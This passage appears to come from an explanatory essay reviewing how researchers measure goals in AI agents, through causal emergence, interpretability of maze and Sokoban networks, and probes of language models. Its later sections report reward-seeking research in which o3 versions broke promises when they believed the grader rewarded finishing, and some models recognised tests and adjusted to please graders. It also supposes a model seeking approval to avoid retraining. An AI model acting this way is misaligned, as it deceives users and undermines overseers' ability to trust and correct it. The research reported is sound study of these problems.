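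Causal emergence instead requires the target to have stronger causal relations than the detailed activations. Suppose three noisy on/off units hold the target, which is the cheese if at least two are on and the corner otherwise. At each step, every unit independently takes the majority's state with probability 0.9 and the opposite state with probability 0.1. The target then stays the same with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

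| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI in bits | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states of the three units | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Two values of Target | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

CP is much higher for Target than for the units, because the present target determines the next target more reliably and more specifically than the units' exact state determines their next exact state. EI is slightly lower, because the next target provides a little less evidence about the previous target than the exact next state does. The first version of causal emergence would therefore reject Target, and the revised version would accept it.

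All these figures would be the same if the three units stored the colour of the maze's walls. Causal emergence measures the strength of a state's causal relations, not what the state represents, so it can't distinguish a goal from any other stable memory. The swap between mazes can distinguish them, because a memory of the wall colour would not redirect the agent to the cheese.

The three units also show why a failed swap is weak evidence. If all three are off and we switch one on, the majority is still off and the target doesn't change, even though it depends only on these three units.

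### A macro agent made of logic gates

IIT picks out the grain at which the agent's own cause-effect power is greatest. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a simulated agent that moves left and right beneath falling blocks. The agent has to catch blocks three or six units wide and avoid those four or five units wide, and it gets 97.7% of them right. Its brain was produced by simulated evolution and has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors.

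The researchers then built a finer version of the same brain from 72 logic gates. Each hidden unit and motor became a black box of 10 to 17 gates, and four steps of the gates made up one step of the brain. Under an earlier version of IIT's formula, the three hidden units had more integrated information than the 43 gates inside them, which had only 0.032. Cutting the weakest connection directly affected only two gates, but at the macroscale the same cut also disrupted how the hidden units constrained one another.

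Albantakis and colleagues also looked for the cause of a single action, "move left", in which one motor is on and the other is off. At the level of individual gates, each motor's output had its own immediate cause, but the two outputs shared no inputs, so nothing caused the combination as a whole. At the macroscale, the states of one sensor and two hidden units together caused the combination.

Part of this contrast comes from comparing different lengths of time. One step of the brain is four steps of the gates, and both motors depend on the output gate of the same hidden unit four gate steps earlier. The macroscale also had an advantage because the researchers designed the gates to reproduce it, and they couldn't check every other grouping. Under IIT's 2025 formula, the gates would have a φ of 0 simply because they are deterministic, so both grains would need a new calculation.

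The analysis concerns what the agent is and what caused its action. It doesn't identify a state that represents catching a block, so only the agent's success at the task suggests it has that goal. Under IIT, the maze agent's goal could fail to count as real even when the swap succeeds every time, because a network whose signals only run forwards doesn't exist for itself at any grain.

### Cheese, boxes and plans

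In an early experiment, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained in mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including that from the cheese to the fork between the two routes, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

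About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations whose positions correspond to positions in the maze. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

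This is good evidence that a state inside the network represents where the cheese is and affects the network's choices. But in terms of the two-valued example, the channels hold the target's position, not which object is the target. In a person, we would call this a belief about where the cheese is and distinguish it from wanting the cheese. Mini and colleagues could also make the network seek cheese less often by subtracting the change in activations that the cheese produces, but this had much the same effect as hiding the cheese. They did not isolate a state that determines whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner.

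In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied plans instead. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it must push four boxes onto four marked squares without getting any stuck. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict which squares it would later step on and in which direction it would push each box. These predictions form a plan, which became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

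To test whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, the researchers made 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers then changed its activations to represent "never" on squares along the short route and to represent the first move of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

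| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results strongly support the claim that represented plans cause the agent's choices. They don't locate its goal, because the agent was still trying to get the boxes onto the marked squares. It reached the same end by a worse route, which is behavioural evidence that it has this goal.

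The network may have no separate state for that end. An agent that only plays one game doesn't need a state that stores what the game is about, because this can be built into its fixed weights. An interchange intervention couldn't reveal such a goal, since every source run would have the same one.

### Goals in language models

A language model's goals are easier to vary because each prompt can give it a different one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a text grid. The model always succeeded when it first needed a key to open a door. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

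A non-linear probe recovered about 70% of the grid's contents from the model's activations, including the approximate position of the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid decoded from the activations. Many failures therefore seem to come from a false belief about the maze rather than a missing goal.

The causal evidence was much weaker. Arghal and colleagues changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing the activations in every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid. The study supports the claims that the model behaves as if it had the goal and that its activations carry information about the goal, but it leaves open whether that information causes the moves.

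*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar gap. A probe on activations from late in an agent's reasoning predicted how firmly the agent had settled on an action, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the length of the reasoning alone. But replacing parts of those activations with ones from a run in which the agent favoured another action did not reliably produce that action. According to the paper, this does not show that the activations are causally irrelevant, since the experiments covered only certain layers and directions. If the information is stored redundantly, as in the three-unit example, changing part of it may have no effect.

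Other researchers have tested for a goal that nobody gives in the prompt. A reward-seeking model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The same answer usually satisfies users, developers and the grader, so ordinary behaviour rarely reveals which of them a model is trying to satisfy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed.

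They then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is stronger than ordinary behavioural evidence because the researchers changed what the model believed and saw its choices change accordingly. The method also identified the right party in models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. But the method doesn't locate a state that represents the goal, since training on documents can change weights throughout the network.

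Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic that did look inside a model. Steering Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This result comes closest to showing that a represented goal causes a language model's choices. But as with the cheese, the model could represent the grader without having the goal of pleasing it.

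### Measures of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a formula. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese also gives this move a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because they are equally predictable.

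In bits, the first two scores are 0.28 and 1. These are also the EI values for the effect of the cheese's position on the mouse's move. In this simple case, a measure based on the intentional stance and a measure of causal strength give the same results.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes a goal can refer to. Any agent with perfectly predictable behaviour gets the maximum score if we allow the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about outcomes in the world, such as getting the cheese. They also point out that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

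Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a mouse on ice chooses between a left and a right square, and slips into the other one a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to left once it has learned this, while one that goes right out of habit won't.

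A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with its designers would pass, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. They likewise generally count the training process as an agent, but not the trained network with its weights fixed. The maze and Sokoban networks would probably fail by themselves, despite the evidence for states that guide their choices. The test is therefore more informative about where a goal comes from than about whether a network now contains one.

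### The choice of frame

According to Abel and colleagues, any measurement of agency depends on the observer's choices: where the agent ends and its environment begins, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame. Without limits on what counts as a goal, a broken thermostat would have the goal of always setting the room to 20°C, and a rock would have the goal of rolling downhill.

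The problem remains when we look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency by whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings. We can interpret even a machine with no outputs as acting on the world.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

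That conclusion is too strong. Experiments could answer many of their questions, such as whether the mouse would go after a different piece of cheese. If two descriptions of a goal always predict the same behaviour, there may be no fact about which is right, but there are still many facts about which goals the mouse doesn't have. As with alignment maps, the system determines the result once researchers have specified the frame, and they can prefer frames that predict behaviour well in new situations.

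### Across situations and over time

A researcher can test a feature such as "first pair same" by changing it and checking one answer. A goal is harder to establish because it calls for different actions in different places. An agent that turns left in one maze may be seeking the cheese, following a habit or copying a stored move, and the researcher can only tell which by testing it in more mazes. Even then, more than one description may fit the results. We could describe the 2023 maze network as having two goals and switching between them, or as having a single goal of reaching the cheese if it is close and the corner if it isn't.

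A goal must also last. The target in the three-unit example has a 0.972 probability of staying the same at each step, but only a 57% chance of lasting 20 steps unchanged. CP can therefore be high over one step even if the agent's target often changes halfway through a long maze.

Watching an agent for longer helps to distinguish its final goals from steps towards them, but short tests can't always do so. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. For example, if an agent's goal is an outcome next week that it can affect only through an outcome tomorrow, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's.

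Reward-seeking raises the same difficulty. One model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, while another wants it only to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues don't try to tell them apart, since both do what they think the grader rewards. The two should behave differently once the grader has no power over them, but a model may not believe that the grader has none. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, models recognised that they were being tested, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.
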